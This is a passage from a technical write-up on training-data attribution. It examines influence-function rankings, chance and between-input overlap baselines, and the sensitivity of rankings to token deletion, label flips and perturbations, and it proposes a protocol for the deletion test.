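Chance produces more overlap when $k$ is large relative to $n$. *IAEval* (Gu, Shen and colleagues, 2023) measured the overlap between the top 1,000 training examples for pairs of similar test inputs. With nearest-neighbour search, the overlap was 30.5% on a Chinese sentiment dataset and 10.3% on SST-2. Chance alone would give 10.4% on the Chinese dataset, which has only 9,600 training examples, and 1.5% on SST-2, which has 67,349. The SST-2 result is therefore stronger relative to chance, at about seven times the chance rate compared with about three times for the Chinese dataset.

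An overlap rate above chance is still very weak evidence that a method's explanations are good. A method that returned the same ten training examples for every test input would score 100% in the deletion test, though its explanations would be useless.

### When the ranking barely depends on the input

A better baseline is between-input overlap, the overlap rate between the top-k sets of two unrelated test inputs. It can be far above chance because some training examples rank high for almost any input. The influence formula shows why. Write $g_{\text{test}}$ and $g_i$ for the gradients of the test input and the training example. The score is then

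$$g_{\text{test}}^\top H^{-1}g_i=\lVert g_{\text{test}}\rVert\;\lVert H^{-1}g_i\rVert\;\cos\phi_i ,$$

where $\phi_i$ is the angle between $g_{\text{test}}$ and $H^{-1}g_i$. The length $\lVert g_{\text{test}}\rVert$ is the same for every training example, so it doesn't affect the ranking. The length $\lVert H^{-1}g_i\rVert$ does affect it, but has nothing to do with the test input. Only the angle connects the two texts.

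Suppose an outlier's gradient has length 10 and a cosine of 0.2 with the test gradient, while an ordinary example's gradient has length 1 and a cosine of 0.9. The outlier scores 2.0 and the ordinary example 0.9, so the outlier ranks first even though its gradient points in a quite different direction from the test gradient. If deleting a token halved the outlier's cosine, it would still rank first. The top of the ranking would look stable mostly because the outlier's gradient is large.

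Barshan and colleagues measured how often this repetition happens. They computed the five most supportive training images for each of 10,000 test images from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. With plain influence functions, these 50,000 selections included only 4,869 distinct images. Drawing five at random from the 50,000 training images for each test image would have given about 31,600.

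RelatIF divides by the length of the parameter shift, $\lVert H^{-1}g_i\rVert$, so only the cosine determines the ranking. In the numerical example, the ordinary training example now ranks higher, 0.9 to 0.2. On CIFAR-10, the two versions of RelatIF returned 26,381 and 26,550 distinct images, not far below the number for random draws. These images were also less unusual. The model gave their labels an average probability of about 0.91 to 0.92, compared with 0.51 for the images that plain influence functions selected.

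For the name *Vasyukov*, plain influence functions returned six Russian names that the surname network had misclassified as Japanese, such as *Tokovoi* and *Bakai*. RelatIF returned six names ending in *-kov*. Deleting a letter from *Vasyukov* might well change the first list less than the second, but the second clearly better explains why the network classified the name as Russian.

RelatIF's more specific lists do not seem to lose much actual influence. In a separate experiment on handwritten digits, Barshan and colleagues removed the top-ranked training image and retrained. The test loss changed by an average of 0.0106 for plain influence and 0.0084 for RelatIF, while the parameters moved about ten times as far for plain influence.

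The same problem arises in attribution for language models. *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods* (2026) explains that LESS, a method for choosing fine-tuning data, compares gradients by cosine similarity to keep long answers from dominating through the size of their gradients.

A count of distinct examples gives only a lower bound on between-input overlap. If many test inputs draw their top-k sets from $D$ distinct examples, the average overlap is smallest when the sets use all $D$ equally often. Each example then appears in a fraction $k/D$ of the sets, so the overlap between two inputs is about $k/D$. For plain influence on CIFAR-10 this is $5/4869$, or 0.1%, which is ten times chance. The true overlap would be higher if some examples appear in many more sets than others, but the count alone isn't enough to tell how uneven the distribution was.

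For some language models, even the lower bound on between-input overlap is large. Yu, Atanasova and Augenstein (2024), in *Revealing the Parametric Knowledge of Language Models*, fine-tuned three small models on natural language inference using 10,000 MNLI pairs, the same number as in the original deletion test. They collected the ten most influential training pairs for every test input. The combined lists contained 588 distinct pairs for OPT-125m, 102 for Pythia-410m and 30 for BLOOM-560m, so the average between-input overlap must be at least about 1.7%, 10% and 33% respectively.

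So for BLOOM-560m, two unrelated sentence pairs would share at least about a third of their ten most influential training examples. That is as high as the 33.0% overlap that Han and colleagues found after deleting the most negative token. If their BERT model behaved like BLOOM-560m, the deletion would have changed the list as much as switching to an unrelated sentence pair.

There are reasons to doubt that it did. Yu and colleagues computed gradients only for the final classification layer, while Han and colleagues also included four transformer layers. In the final layer, the gradient is the prediction error multiplied by the text's internal representation, which leaves little room for the gradients of two texts with the same label to differ. Yu and colleagues also found that larger models gave fewer distinct examples, but their three models come from three different families, so size may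 not be the cause. The Hessian probably isn't the cause either, because a plain gradient dot product, which omits it, gave almost the same counts (569, 102 and 30).

Gu and colleagues tested three methods on pairs of similar inputs and treated high overlap as a sign of stability. On a Chinese question-matching dataset, overlap was 1.2% for both nearest-neighbour search and gradient cosine, and 44% for representer point selection. On SST-2, overlap for representer point selection was 66%, almost exactly what Han and colleagues found after deleting the most positive token, although Gu and colleagues were comparing different sentences.

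Gu and colleagues called the result abnormal and looked for the cause. Representer scores depend partly on the training example's own loss gradient, which is the same whatever the test input. A small group of question pairs had much larger gradients than the rest and made up 98% of the top 1,000. Gu and colleagues checked 100 of these pairs by hand and found that 26 had the wrong label, compared with 5 of 100 randomly chosen pairs. Representer selection had the highest apparent stability but was by far the worst method at finding relevant data. When they trained new sentiment models on each method's top examples, the models trained on representer selections reached 45.0% accuracy on SST-2, against 91.6% for nearest-neighbour search.

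Overlap isn't always this high. *Training data attribution in diffusion models via mirrored unlearning and noise-consistent skew* (2026) measures between-output overlap for models that generate images. Most methods scored between 2% and 7%, compared with the 2% expected from random sets.

Han and colleagues did not report the overlap between different inputs, although they could have computed it with little extra computation. Their 30 original inference rankings form 435 pairs, and their 50 film-review rankings form 1,225. The only published clue is that two of the HANS pairs share at least four of their top ten training examples. If 40% were typical for unrelated inputs, the 46.0% overlap after deleting the most positive token would be barely distinguishable from it.

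### How precise are the original averages?

Han and colleagues averaged over 50 film reviews and 30 sentence pairs, and they did not publish the values for individual inputs. It is still possible to work out how uncertain the averages could be. Overlap rates lie between 0 and 1, so for a given mean $\mu$ the standard deviation is largest when every input scores either 0 or 1. It then equals $\sqrt{\mu(1-\mu)}$, and the standard error of a mean over $m$ inputs is at most about

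$$\sqrt{\frac{\mu(1-\mu)}{m}} .$$

If every input kept either none or all ten of its examples, the standard error would be 9.1 percentage points for the 46.0% overlap in inference and 8.6 points for the 33.0% overlap. The true standard errors are probably smaller, because some inputs must have kept a number in between, such as three or six.

The surprising result in the original paper depends on the 13-point gap between these two numbers. Because both averages come from the same 30 inputs, the uncertainty of the gap depends on how the two overlap rates vary together. Suppose each has a standard deviation of 30 points. If the two are uncorrelated across inputs, the 95% interval for the gap runs from about −2 to 28 points, which includes zero. They might instead be correlated because some sentence pairs have rankings that change easily whichever word is deleted. With a correlation of 0.5, the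 interval is about 2 to 24 points. Computing the actual interval requires the overlap rates for each input, not just the published averages.

The same gap appears for the top 20, 50 and 100, but that adds little evidence. These are longer versions of the same lists for the same 30 inputs, so an unusual sample of inputs would affect all of them.

The data show fairly convincingly that deleting a token with an extreme saliency score disturbs the ranking more than deleting a median one. In inference, deleting the most positive token left 33 points less overlap than deleting the median one. Even with the largest possible standard deviations and no correlation between the two overlap rates, the standard error of that difference would be about 12 points. For film reviews, the corresponding gap is 19 points, with a standard error of at most 8.5. The evidence on which extreme matters more is much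 weaker. Han and colleagues took the 10-point gap between the most positive and most negative tokens in film reviews as confirmation of their expectation, but it is as uncertain as the corresponding gap in inference.

### A protocol for the deletion test

Most of these problems are cheap to fix, and a new deletion test could proceed as follows.

1. Choose $k$, the sign convention and the method of deletion before looking at any results. Report the overlap rate for at least two values of $k$, along with rank-biased overlap and its $p$. Group near-duplicate training examples and give the results with and without grouping.

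2. Use enough test inputs. If the difference between two deletions has a standard deviation of 30 points across inputs, a 95% interval of ±5 points requires about 140 inputs. Include ordinary inputs from the same source as the training data as well as diagnostic ones like HANS.

3. Delete the words with the highest and lowest saliency, the word closest to zero, and several random words. Remove whole words, and choose random words that the tokenizer splits into the same number of pieces as the salient ones. The edited inputs then have the same length, so a difference in overlap can't come from one deletion simply removing more text.

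4. Save the predicted label and its probability before and after each deletion. Report inputs whose label flipped separately from those whose label stayed the same. Ghorbani and colleagues avoided the problem by allowing only alterations that left the predicted label unchanged. For flipped inputs, it is also worth recomputing the scores with the loss for the original label, which separates the effect of the missing word from the effect of explaining a different answer.

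5. Measure between-input overlap using pairs of inputs with the same predicted label. The most supportive training examples usually have the predicted label themselves, so including pairs with opposite labels would make the baseline too low.

6. Measure rerun overlap as well, by scoring the unchanged input again with a different random seed and, if possible, after retraining. This gives a realistic ceiling. With between-input overlap $b$ and rerun overlap $r$, the quantity $(o-b)/(r-b)$ is 0 when a deletion changes the list as much as switching inputs does, and 1 when it changes the list no more than a rerun does. An overlap of 46% would give 0.32 if $b$ were 30% and $r$ were 80%, but 0.48 if they were 1% and 95%.

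7. Publish the overlap rate for every input and plot the distribution. An average of 50% could mean that every explanation lost half its examples, or that half the explanations survived intact and the others vanished.

8. Calculate intervals for paired differences. For each input, subtract the overlap after one deletion from the overlap after another. Then resample the inputs with replacement a few thousand times and take the middle 95% of the resulting averages. For between-input overlap, resample inputs rather than pairs, because each input belongs to many pairs. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) reports its results in a similar way for a different kind of explanation. It compares the internal features behind a model's answer across five wordings of the same prompt, and gives the overlap with a chance baseline and bootstrap intervals.

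With five random words per input and one rerun without retraining, the test requires ten rankings for each of 140 inputs. At the original speed of ten minutes per ranking, it would take about ten days on one graphics card.

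## Why does deleting a token change the ranking?

Deleting a token from the test input changes neither the trained model nor the training data, so most of the influence formula stays the same. Everything on the training side fits into one vector per example:

$$I_i=\nabla_\theta L_{\hat y}^{\top}\,v_i,\qquad v_i=H^{-1}\nabla_\theta L(z_i,\hat\theta).$$

The influence score $I_i$ of training example $z_i$ is the dot product of a vector $v_i$ and the test gradient $\nabla_\theta L_{\hat y}$. Deleting a token from the test input changes the gradient but not $v_i$. A change in the gradient's length multiplies every score by the same factor, so the ranking can change only if the gradient's direction changes.

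### Confidence changes the scores but not their order

Han and colleagues expected the largest change in the ranking after deleting the most positive token, because the model should then be less confident. The step from confidence to ranking is weaker than it looks. Let $p$ be the probability of the predicted label when there are two labels, and let $m=\log\frac{p}{1-p}$ be its log-odds. The loss is $-\log p=\log(1+e^{-m})$, and the chain rule gives

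$$\nabla_\theta L_{\hat y}=-\frac{e^{-m}}{1+e^{-m}}\,\nabla_\theta m=-(1-p)\,\nabla_\theta m .$$

Confidence affects the influence scores only through the factor $1-p$, which is the same for every training example. Suppose a deletion lowers $p$ from 0.90 to 0.60 and leaves $\nabla_\theta m$ unchanged. The factor rises from 0.1 to 0.4, so every influence score quadruples and the overlap rate is 100%. If $p$ instead rose from 0.90 to 0.99, every score would be divided by ten and the ranking would still be the same.

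Sampling noise in LiSSA would not change this either, at least in the original code. Each LiSSA step is linear in the vector it starts from, and the code draws the same training examples for both inputs, so quadrupling the test gradient quadruples the estimate, apart from rounding.

The pair about the athlete and the senator nearly fits this pattern. Hiding *encouraged* roughly tripled the influence scores, but eight of the top ten training examples remained in the top ten.

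Raising or lowering the model's confidence alone does not change the ranking. The result for sentence pairs, where deleting evidence against the prediction changed the ranking most, is therefore less surprising than it would be if the ranking depended on confidence.

Both original tasks have two labels. The same relation holds for any number of labels if $m$ compares the predicted label with all the others combined, as Yu, Wang and colleagues show in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026).

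### How far the gradient has to turn

A model with two parameters might have three training examples with the vectors $A=(1,0)$, $B=(0,1.5)$ and $C=(0.8,0.6)$. Each example's score is the dot product of its vector with the test gradient.

| Test gradient | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1), original | 2.0 | 1.5 | 2.2 | C, A, B |
| (1, 0.5), halved | 1.0 | 0.75 | 1.1 | C, A, B |
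| (0.5, 1), turned | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 | B, C, A |
| (−2, −1), reversed | −2.0 | −1.5 | −2.2 | B, A, C |

Halving the gradient changes nothing. Turning it by 37 degrees puts the last example first.

A much smaller turn would have changed the top-ranked example. Example $i$ outranks example $j$ as long as $\nabla_\theta L_{\hat y}\cdot(v_i-v_j)$ is positive, so the two trade places when the gradient crosses the line perpendicular to $v_i-v_j$. Turning the gradient about 8 degrees one way from its original direction puts A first, and turning it about 15 degrees the other way puts B first. With 10,000 training examples, several scores usually fall just above and just below the cutoff for the top ten, so a small turn can move some examples into the top ten and others out.

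Koh and Liang derive a formula for logistic regression in which the test gradient has the same direction as the test input's vector $x_{\text{test}}$, up to a sign for the label. When the inputs are word counts, deleting a word that occurs once changes one entry of this vector from 1 to 0. In a review of five different words, deleting any one word turns the vector, and therefore the gradient, by about 27 degrees.

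A deleted word's learned weight determines its saliency in this model but doesn't affect how far the gradient turns. Deleting *moving* turns the gradient as far as deleting *film* does. The two deletions may still change the ranking by different amounts, because the words occur in different training examples. Unless the label flips, a high saliency score is no reason to expect a larger change in the ranking.

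BERT is different because each word alters the internal representation of the whole text. The output layer computes the log-odds as $m=u\cdot h+c$, where $h$ is the representation of the input, $u$ is the difference between the two labels' weight vectors and $c$ is a constant. For the weights in this layer, the gradient of $m$ points along $h$. If a deletion changes $h$ by $\Delta h$, the log-odds change by $\Delta m=u\cdot\Delta h$, and therefore

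$$\lVert\Delta h\rVert\ \ge\ \frac{|\Delta m|}{\lVert u\rVert}.$$

A large change in the log-odds requires a large movement of $h$, but $h$ can also move far without changing the log-odds much, because movement at right angles to $u$ does not affect them.

This could explain why tokens at both ends of the saliency scale disturbed the ranking more than median tokens did in both tasks, and why median tokens still disturbed it somewhat. It isn't proven, because $h$ could get longer without changing direction, and the original scores also include gradients from four transformer layers below the output. Recording the angle between the two test gradients for each deletion would settle this, and would need almost no extra computation because the code already computes both gradients.

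### When the predicted label flips

A prediction flip reverses the gradient. The original code switches the loss to whichever label the model now predicts. If $p$ still stands for the probability of the *old* label, the new loss is $-\log(1-p)$, and its gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta\big[-\log(1-p)\big]=+\,p\,\nabla_\theta m .$$

The sign in front of $\nabla_\theta m$ has changed from minus to plus. If $\nabla_\theta m$ stays the same, every influence score changes sign and the ranking reverses. The examples that most supported the old label now most oppose the new one. Even training examples that rank near the top for almost every input with the old label fall to the bottom.

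A tiny change in the model's output can reverse the ranking. At $p=0.51$, the test gradient is $-0.49\,\nabla_\theta m$. At $p=0.49$, after the label switches, it is $+0.49\,\nabla_\theta m$. This drop of two percentage points in probability can reduce the overlap rate from 100% to zero. If the loss still used the original label, the gradient at $p=0.49$ would be $-0.51\,\nabla_\theta m$ and the ranking would not change.

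Flips could account for much of the instability in inference. As an illustration only, suppose that inputs with a flip keep none of their top ten and all other inputs keep 79.3%, the average after deleting a median token. If $f$ is the share of inputs that flip, the average overlap is $(1-f)\times 79.3\%$. This equals the reported 46.0% for the most positive token when

$$f=1-\frac{46.0}{79.3}\approx 0.42 ,$$

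or 12 to 13 of the 30 sentence pairs.

The same calculation is much less convincing for the most negative token, where flips should be rarer. Flips would have to occur in about 58% of the pairs to produce the 33.0% overlap. Overlap rates for individual inputs would help to test whether flips are responsible, even without the labels. If they are, the pairs should split into one group that shares almost no examples and another that shares about eight out of ten.

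A standard test in saliency research, described in *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (2022), removes the most important token from an input and checks whether the label changes. The average result over many inputs would show whether a flip rate of 42% is realistic for a single deleted token, but that number is missing here. A related measure counts how much text must be removed before the label changes. In *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (2021), removing tokens in order of importance flipped predictions on one dataset, ADR, after an average of 34% of the tokens with one scoring method and 77% with another. Single-token flips would be rare at those rates. But that study used different models and datasets, and a single token makes up a larger share of a short HANS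 pair than of a long text.

*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) removes tokens from the input of decoder-only language models in steps of 5% and records the probability that the predicted label flips instead of the drop in confidence. This measure suits the deletion test well because crossing the boundary between labels reverses the ranking.

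### Words that the two texts share

Deleting a word can also affect the ranking more directly. If *moving* links the test input to a training review that also contains *moving*, deleting it breaks the link. *First is Better Than Last for Language Data Influence* (Yeh, Taly and colleagues, 2022) introduces TracIn-WE, which makes these links visible by applying TracIn only to the word-embedding table, the layer that stores one vector for each word.

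A text's loss depends on a row of this table only if the corresponding word occurs in the text. For every other word the gradient is zero. The dot product of two texts' gradients therefore reduces to a sum over the words they share:

$$\text{TracIn-WE}(x,x')=\sum_{w\,\in\,x\cap x'}\nabla_{\theta_w}L(x)\cdot\nabla_{\theta_w}L(x'),$$

where $\theta_w$ is the row for word $w$. (This uses the sign convention of the earlier sections and omits the sum over checkpoints.)

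Yeh and colleagues give an example from a model that detects toxic comments. A toxic test comment complains that someone is *too lazy to remember anything*. A non-toxic training comment that also contains *lazy* has a score of −9.2, so it counts against the prediction. The word *lazy* contributes −7.6 of this, while *you*, *end* and *too* contribute about −0.3 each. For a second toxic comment, which mentions *the lazy days of summer* and tells the reader to end their life, the same training comment scores −3.45, with *end* contributing −3.12 and *lazy* only −0.25.

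Deleting *lazy* from the first comment would remove its term and, if nothing else changed, move the score from −9.2 to −1.6. But the gradient for each remaining word would also change, because it passes through all the higher layers and so depends on the rest of the sentence.

Sentence pairs that all contain *not* show the size of this context effect. For two entailment pairs with the hypotheses *I do not like him* and *I do not like to read*, the term for *not* was 0.34. When the second pair used *not* in the phrase *not only*, the term was −0.05. So deleting a neighbouring word can weaken the link between two texts even though both still contain the shared word.

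Some training examples stay linked to the test input whichever token is deleted, because BERT adds a start token and an end token to each input, and their gradients reflect the meaning of the whole text. Yeh and colleagues compared *I think he is very annoying* / *I don't like him* with two other pairs that share no words with it. The start and end tokens contributed 1.15 for a pair about finding reading boring and −0.05 for an unrelated pair about music.

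But ordinary words seem to carry most of the useful information. Yeh and colleagues removed the most supportive training examples for toxic-comment test inputs and retrained the model. Its output for the correct label fell by an average of 0.100 when TracIn-WE selected the examples, but rose by 0.016 when the selection used only the start and end tokens.

This exact route was closed in the original deletion test. Han and colleagues froze the embedding table and left it out of the influence scores, so no score contained a term for a shared row. (Freezing the table during training is not enough by itself. Yeh and colleagues did that in one experiment and still computed their scores from its gradients.)

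Shared words can still matter in the upper layers. For a weight matrix there, write $a_s$ for the vector that enters the layer at position $s$ of the test input, and $\delta_s$ for the gradient of the loss at the layer's output. With primes for the training text, and leaving out the Hessian, the layer contributes

$$\sum_{s,t}(a_s\cdot a'_t)\,(\delta_s\cdot\delta'_t)$$

to the influence score. In the embedding layer, $a_s\cdot a'_t$ is 1 for the same word and 0 for different words, which gives TracIn-WE. Higher up, the vectors describe words in context, so *moving* can also match *touching*. Deleting a token removes all the terms for its position and alters the others, because BERT mixes information between positions. A deleted word can therefore affect the scores of training examples that never contained it.

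This fits the finding that film reviews containing the most salient word tended to have high influence even when the embedding table was frozen. Repeating the deletion test with TracIn-WE would show how much more the ranking changes when shared words can also affect influence directly through their embeddings.

### Which training examples make a token salient?

Meng, Fan and colleagues (2020), in *Pair the Dots*, connect saliency and influence without deleting anything from the test input. They first find the token with the highest saliency, then ask which training examples made it salient. Saliency depends on the model's parameters just as the loss does, so one can put it in the influence formula in place of the loss. For a saliency score $s(t)$, the effect of giving training example $z_i$ extra weight is

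$$\frac{d\,s(t)}{d\epsilon_i}=-\nabla_\theta s(t)^{\top}H^{-1}\nabla_\theta L(z_i,\hat\theta).$$

In the review *i loved it!*, the salient token is *loved*. For BERT, the most influential training examples include *i loved this film* and *old people will love this movie*. For an older type of network, they also include a phrase about *an ideal love story*, where *love* has a different sense.

The method can also explain mistakes. In one case, the model classified a film review as positive because of the word *best*, although the review recommends low expectations as the best way to enjoy the film. The training examples responsible for this include *another best of the year selection*. To find the important word inside a training example, Meng and colleagues leave the test input intact, replace each word of the training example with a placeholder for unknown words, and see how the influence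 changes.

Their formula turns out to be closely related to the deletion test. Suppose that one blanks out token $t$ by replacing its embedding with zeros, as the saliency score imagines. To first order, the influence score of training example $i$ changes by

$$\Delta I_i\approx -e(t)\cdot\nabla_{e(t)}\big[\nabla_\theta L_{\hat y}^{\top}v_i\big]=\nabla_\theta s(t)^{\top}v_i=-\frac{d\,s(t)}{d\epsilon_i}.$$

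The middle step only swaps the order of two derivatives, with $s(t)=-\nabla_{e(t)}L_{\hat y}\cdot e(t)$ before rescaling. (Meng and colleagues define saliency slightly differently, from the gradient of the label's probability and without multiplying by the embedding, so their numbers would not match exactly.)

If giving the training example *a deeply moving portrait* more weight would make *moving* more salient in the test input, then blanking out *moving* lowers that example's influence score. Training examples that made the model depend on a word lose influence when that word is removed, as one would hope.

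The formula also shows why saliency is an unreliable guide to changes in the ranking. The change in an influence score depends on how sensitive the token's saliency is to the parameters, whatever the saliency's value. Part of that change is proportional to the original score and only rescales it. A token might have a high saliency that no training example affects much, perhaps because it comes from pretraining, and deleting that token would hardly change the ranking.

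Meng and colleagues tested their scores by swapping words for synonyms in the training examples they identified and retraining BERT. Altering one training example for each test review lowered accuracy on IMDB film reviews from 93.2% to 68.1%. The drop is less remarkable than it looks because IMDB has as many test reviews as training reviews, 25,000 of each, so one alteration per test review can change a large share of the training data. The experiment supports the idea that these examples matter, but it doesn't show whether the scores predict the effect of deleting the token.

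### Deletion is not a small change

These formulas describe small changes to an embedding, but deleting a word is a large change. Cutting *moving* from *a slow but moving film* leaves *a slow but film*, which may resemble nothing in the training data. The model could be responding to the broken grammar or the shifted positions as well as to the missing evidence.

Models can respond strangely to such fragments. In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) took inputs from reading comprehension, inference and questions about images, and repeatedly removed the least important word for as long as the prediction stayed the same. Most inputs shrank to one or two words. The question *What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?* became *did*, and the model's confidence in its correct answer rose from 0.78 to 0.91.

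People could not make sense of the fragments. On the reading task, human accuracy (measured by F1, which gives credit for partly correct answers) fell from 80.6 to 31.7, while the model's predictions stayed the same because the fragments were constructed to preserve them. When Feng and colleagues asked people to choose between these fragments and ones made by removing words at random, they chose each about equally often.

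Removing *Broncos* from a question about where the Broncos practised made it unanswerable for a human reader, but the model's confidence barely changed. Feng and colleagues attribute such stability to overconfidence, since training never rewards a model for being unsure about a meaningless input. In the deletion test, stable confidence is therefore poor evidence that a deletion was harmless.

Feng and colleagues also found that removing the *least* important word often rearranged the importance scores of all the others. In one question, *advertisement* went from the most important word at one step to the least important at the next. They call this second-order sensitivity, meaning that deleting the word hardly changes the output but does change the gradient. Influence rankings also depend on a gradient, though with respect to parameters instead of embeddings, so deleting a word with low saliency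 could disturb them in the same way.

The parallel is limited because Feng and colleagues used models older than BERT and removed many words in succession, whereas the deletion test removes one. Deleting the median token also left about eight of the top ten training examples in place, so any such effect was moderate on average. In Feng and colleagues' models, the gradient selected the same words for removal as testing each removal directly, so it is not always a bad estimate of what removal does.

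Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) argue in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* that unfamiliar inputs matter because people expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from data. On inputs unlike any in the training data, the output depends heavily on the random starting weights and other choices that nobody meant to explain. For a single trained model, they reject another objection, that one can't tell whether the missing word or the strangeness of the input caused the change. They reason that the removal caused it, since the output changed when someone removed the word.

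If the edited input is unfamiliar to the model, part of the new gradient's direction, and therefore of the new ranking, may also depend on the random seed. One could test this by training several models with different seeds and checking whether the same deletion brings the same new training examples into each model's top ten. The models' agreement on the unedited input would be the baseline.

Unfamiliar inputs may also contribute to the difference between the two original tasks. The sentiment model was trained on many fragments, because SST-2 includes many phrases cut from longer sentences. MNLI consists mostly of complete sentences, so a HANS hypothesis without its verb is probably further from anything in the inference model's training data. This is a guess, and it needs a separate check because deleting words from ordinary MNLI pairs would still produce unfamiliar inputs.

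### Cutting, hiding and replacing

Different ways of removing a word from a text affect the model differently. Hase and colleagues compared five. They trained BERT and RoBERTa, a similar model, with ten random seeds each on SST-2 and on SNLI, an inference dataset. They then removed the same randomly chosen tokens by each method and measured accuracy. Because the tokens were the same, any difference in accuracy came from the method of removal.

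| Method | Side effect | Result in Hase and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Hide the token from attention | Leaves a gap in the positions | One of the two best |
| Replace it with a mask token | Adds a token absent from fine-tuning | One of the two best |
| Cut it out | Shortens the text and moves later words up | Up to 4.7 points below hiding (RoBERTa, SST-2) |
| Replace its embedding with zeros | Leaves an artificial vector that other tokens still attend to | Up to 10.5 points below the mask token (BERT, SST-2) |
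| Average over likely replacement words | Adds the meaning of the new words | Often more than 10 points below the best |

Han and colleagues' code hides tokens from attention, which is one of the less disruptive methods, so their results may understate how much the ranking changes when a user deletes a word. Replacing a token with the zero vector was among the most disruptive. Saliency extrapolates to that change, which is another reason to expect it to predict the effect of a deletion poorly. However, these gaps between methods are the largest that Hase and colleagues found when removing 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens, and the gap for a single token is probably much smaller.

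Researchers disagree about whether a mask token solves the problem. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) replaces words in prompts with mask tokens and argues that this removes the words' meaning without creating unfamiliar inputs. Hase and colleagues use the mask token as their main example of an unfamiliar input. For BERT, both views have some support, because it was pretrained with mask tokens but fine-tuned without them. The case for masking is weaker for the many generative language models trained without a mask token. *Noiser* (2025) warns that even small substitutions or changes to embeddings can push a text outside the training distribution.

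*Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) points out that a token's representation often depends on its position, which is a problem whether one hides a word, cuts it out or masks it. The paper reports that a linear correction to the model's outputs is enough to reduce the bias that missing words cause in predictions. This would only partly fix influence rankings, because a correction that rescales and shifts the log-odds could undo a spurious flip in the prediction but would not change the direction of $\nabla_\theta m$.

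Hase and colleagues recommend changing the training instead. They add a copy of every training example with most of its tokens hidden, so that the model also trains on incomplete texts. This improved accuracy on incomplete inputs by up to 22.9 points and almost eliminated the differences between removal methods, while lowering ordinary test accuracy by only 0.7 points on average.

This remedy has a drawback for training-data attribution that it does not have for saliency. The incomplete copies are themselves training examples, so they compete for places in the top ten, and the retrained model may have learned different things from the original data. It would show how stable the rankings are for a model that handles missing words well, not for the model already in use. For an existing model, a check that takes less computation is to remove the same word in two ways, for instance by hiding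 it and by cutting it out. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) cautions that results depend on the method of removal and that comparisons should keep it the same. If the two new rankings resemble each other much more than either resembles the original, the missing word is a more likely cause of the change than the method of removal.

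## What do other changes to the test input do?

Deleting a salient word is a fairly drastic edit, and the deletion test alone can't show whether a ranking changes because evidence was lost or because the input changed at all. Researchers have also altered test inputs with pixel noise, random words, negation and paraphrases. These studies use different models, attribution methods and measures, so their results can't be compared directly with the original overlap rates, but they narrow down the possible explanations.

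### Noise that leaves the prediction alone

Ghorbani and colleagues tried to change the influence ranking as much as possible with an edit too small for people to see. They froze all but the last layer of InceptionNet v3, an image classifier pretrained on a large collection of labelled photographs, and trained that layer on 1,000 photographs to tell roses from sunflowers. The classifier reached 97.5% accuracy on validation images. They then altered 200 test images and compared the rankings before and after.

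Their attack takes a single step. Each influence score is $I_i=\nabla_\theta L_{\hat y}^{\top}v_i$, and only the first factor depends on the test image $x$. One can therefore work out how the score responds to each pixel, and move every pixel by a fixed amount $\epsilon$ in whichever direction lowers the combined score of the three most influential training images:

$$\delta=-\epsilon\;\mathrm{sign}\Big(\nabla_x\sum_{i=1}^{3}I_i(x)\Big).$$

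When the attack used $\epsilon=8$ (presumably on the usual 0 to 255 pixel scale), only two of the five most influential training images stayed in the top five on average. The scores before and after the attack were essentially uncorrelated. In one case, the model became more confident that the image was a sunflower, while the top training images changed from sunflowers to pink and red roses. In another, the ranking almost reversed. A prediction flip would also reverse a ranking, but the attack is meant to preserve the label, so a reversed ranking doesn't prove that the prediction flipped.

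Two out of five is an overlap of 40%, which is between the 33% and 46% for sentence pairs after deleting a token with extreme saliency. However, the attack targets three of the five images, so the overlap would also be 40% if it displaced only those three. The near-zero correlation is better evidence that the attack disrupted the whole ranking.

Random noise had a much smaller effect. When Ghorbani and colleagues moved each pixel up or down by about 10 at random, the rank correlation only fell to 0.8. The reason is easiest to see in logistic regression, where the test gradient points along $x$. The gap between two training examples' scores is then proportional to $x\cdot u$, where $u=v_i-v_j$. An attack that changes each pixel by $\epsilon$ can choose the signs so that every change moves $x\cdot u$ in the same direction, for a total of $\epsilon\sum_k|u_k|$. Random changes of the same size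 mostly cancel out and typically total $\epsilon\sqrt{\sum_k u_k^2}$. If $u$ has 10,000 entries of equal size, the attack changes $x\cdot u$ about 100 times as much as random noise does. In a deep network the ratio will be different, but the same cancellation occurs.

Ghorbani and colleagues also argue that influence functions become more fragile as inputs get larger, but their derivation is incomplete. They use a model with output $g(w\cdot x)$, whose parameter gradient is $g'(w\cdot x)\,x$. A small change $\delta$ to the input changes this gradient by approximately

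$$g''(w\cdot x)\,(w\cdot\delta)\,x\;+\;g'(w\cdot x)\,\delta .$$

The calculation keeps only the first term, which points along the original gradient and so only rescales the influence scores. The omitted second term can reorder them.

Training changed only the last layer, so the influence scores cover every parameter that was trained on flowers. A single trainable layer is also close to logistic regression, for which the influence formula works well, and it is small enough that Ghorbani and colleagues could compute the attack exactly at that layer's input. They then used backpropagation to carry the attack down to the pixels. The instability therefore probably comes from the frozen layers, which turn a tiny change in pixels into a large change in the features that the last layer receives, rather than from a poor estimate of the Hessian. The experiment doesn't show how rankings would behave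 if influence covered the lower layers too.

Ghorbani and colleagues similarly reason that an explanation can be correct for both the original and the altered image and still change completely, because the network responds differently to the two. They also measured the angle between the direction in which the influence scores change fastest and the direction in which the prediction changes fastest. The two directions were often close to perpendicular, so altering the image can often change the ranking without much effect on the prediction.

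A word can't be changed by 3%, so text has no exact equivalent of this attack. The closest equivalent would be to try every one-word deletion and report the one that changes the ranking most. For a 20-word review, this would take over three hours at the original speed of ten minutes per ranking. The original test instead chose words by their effect on the loss, so its results are a lower bound on how much the worst single deletion could change the ranking.

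### Adding, removing and replacing random tokens

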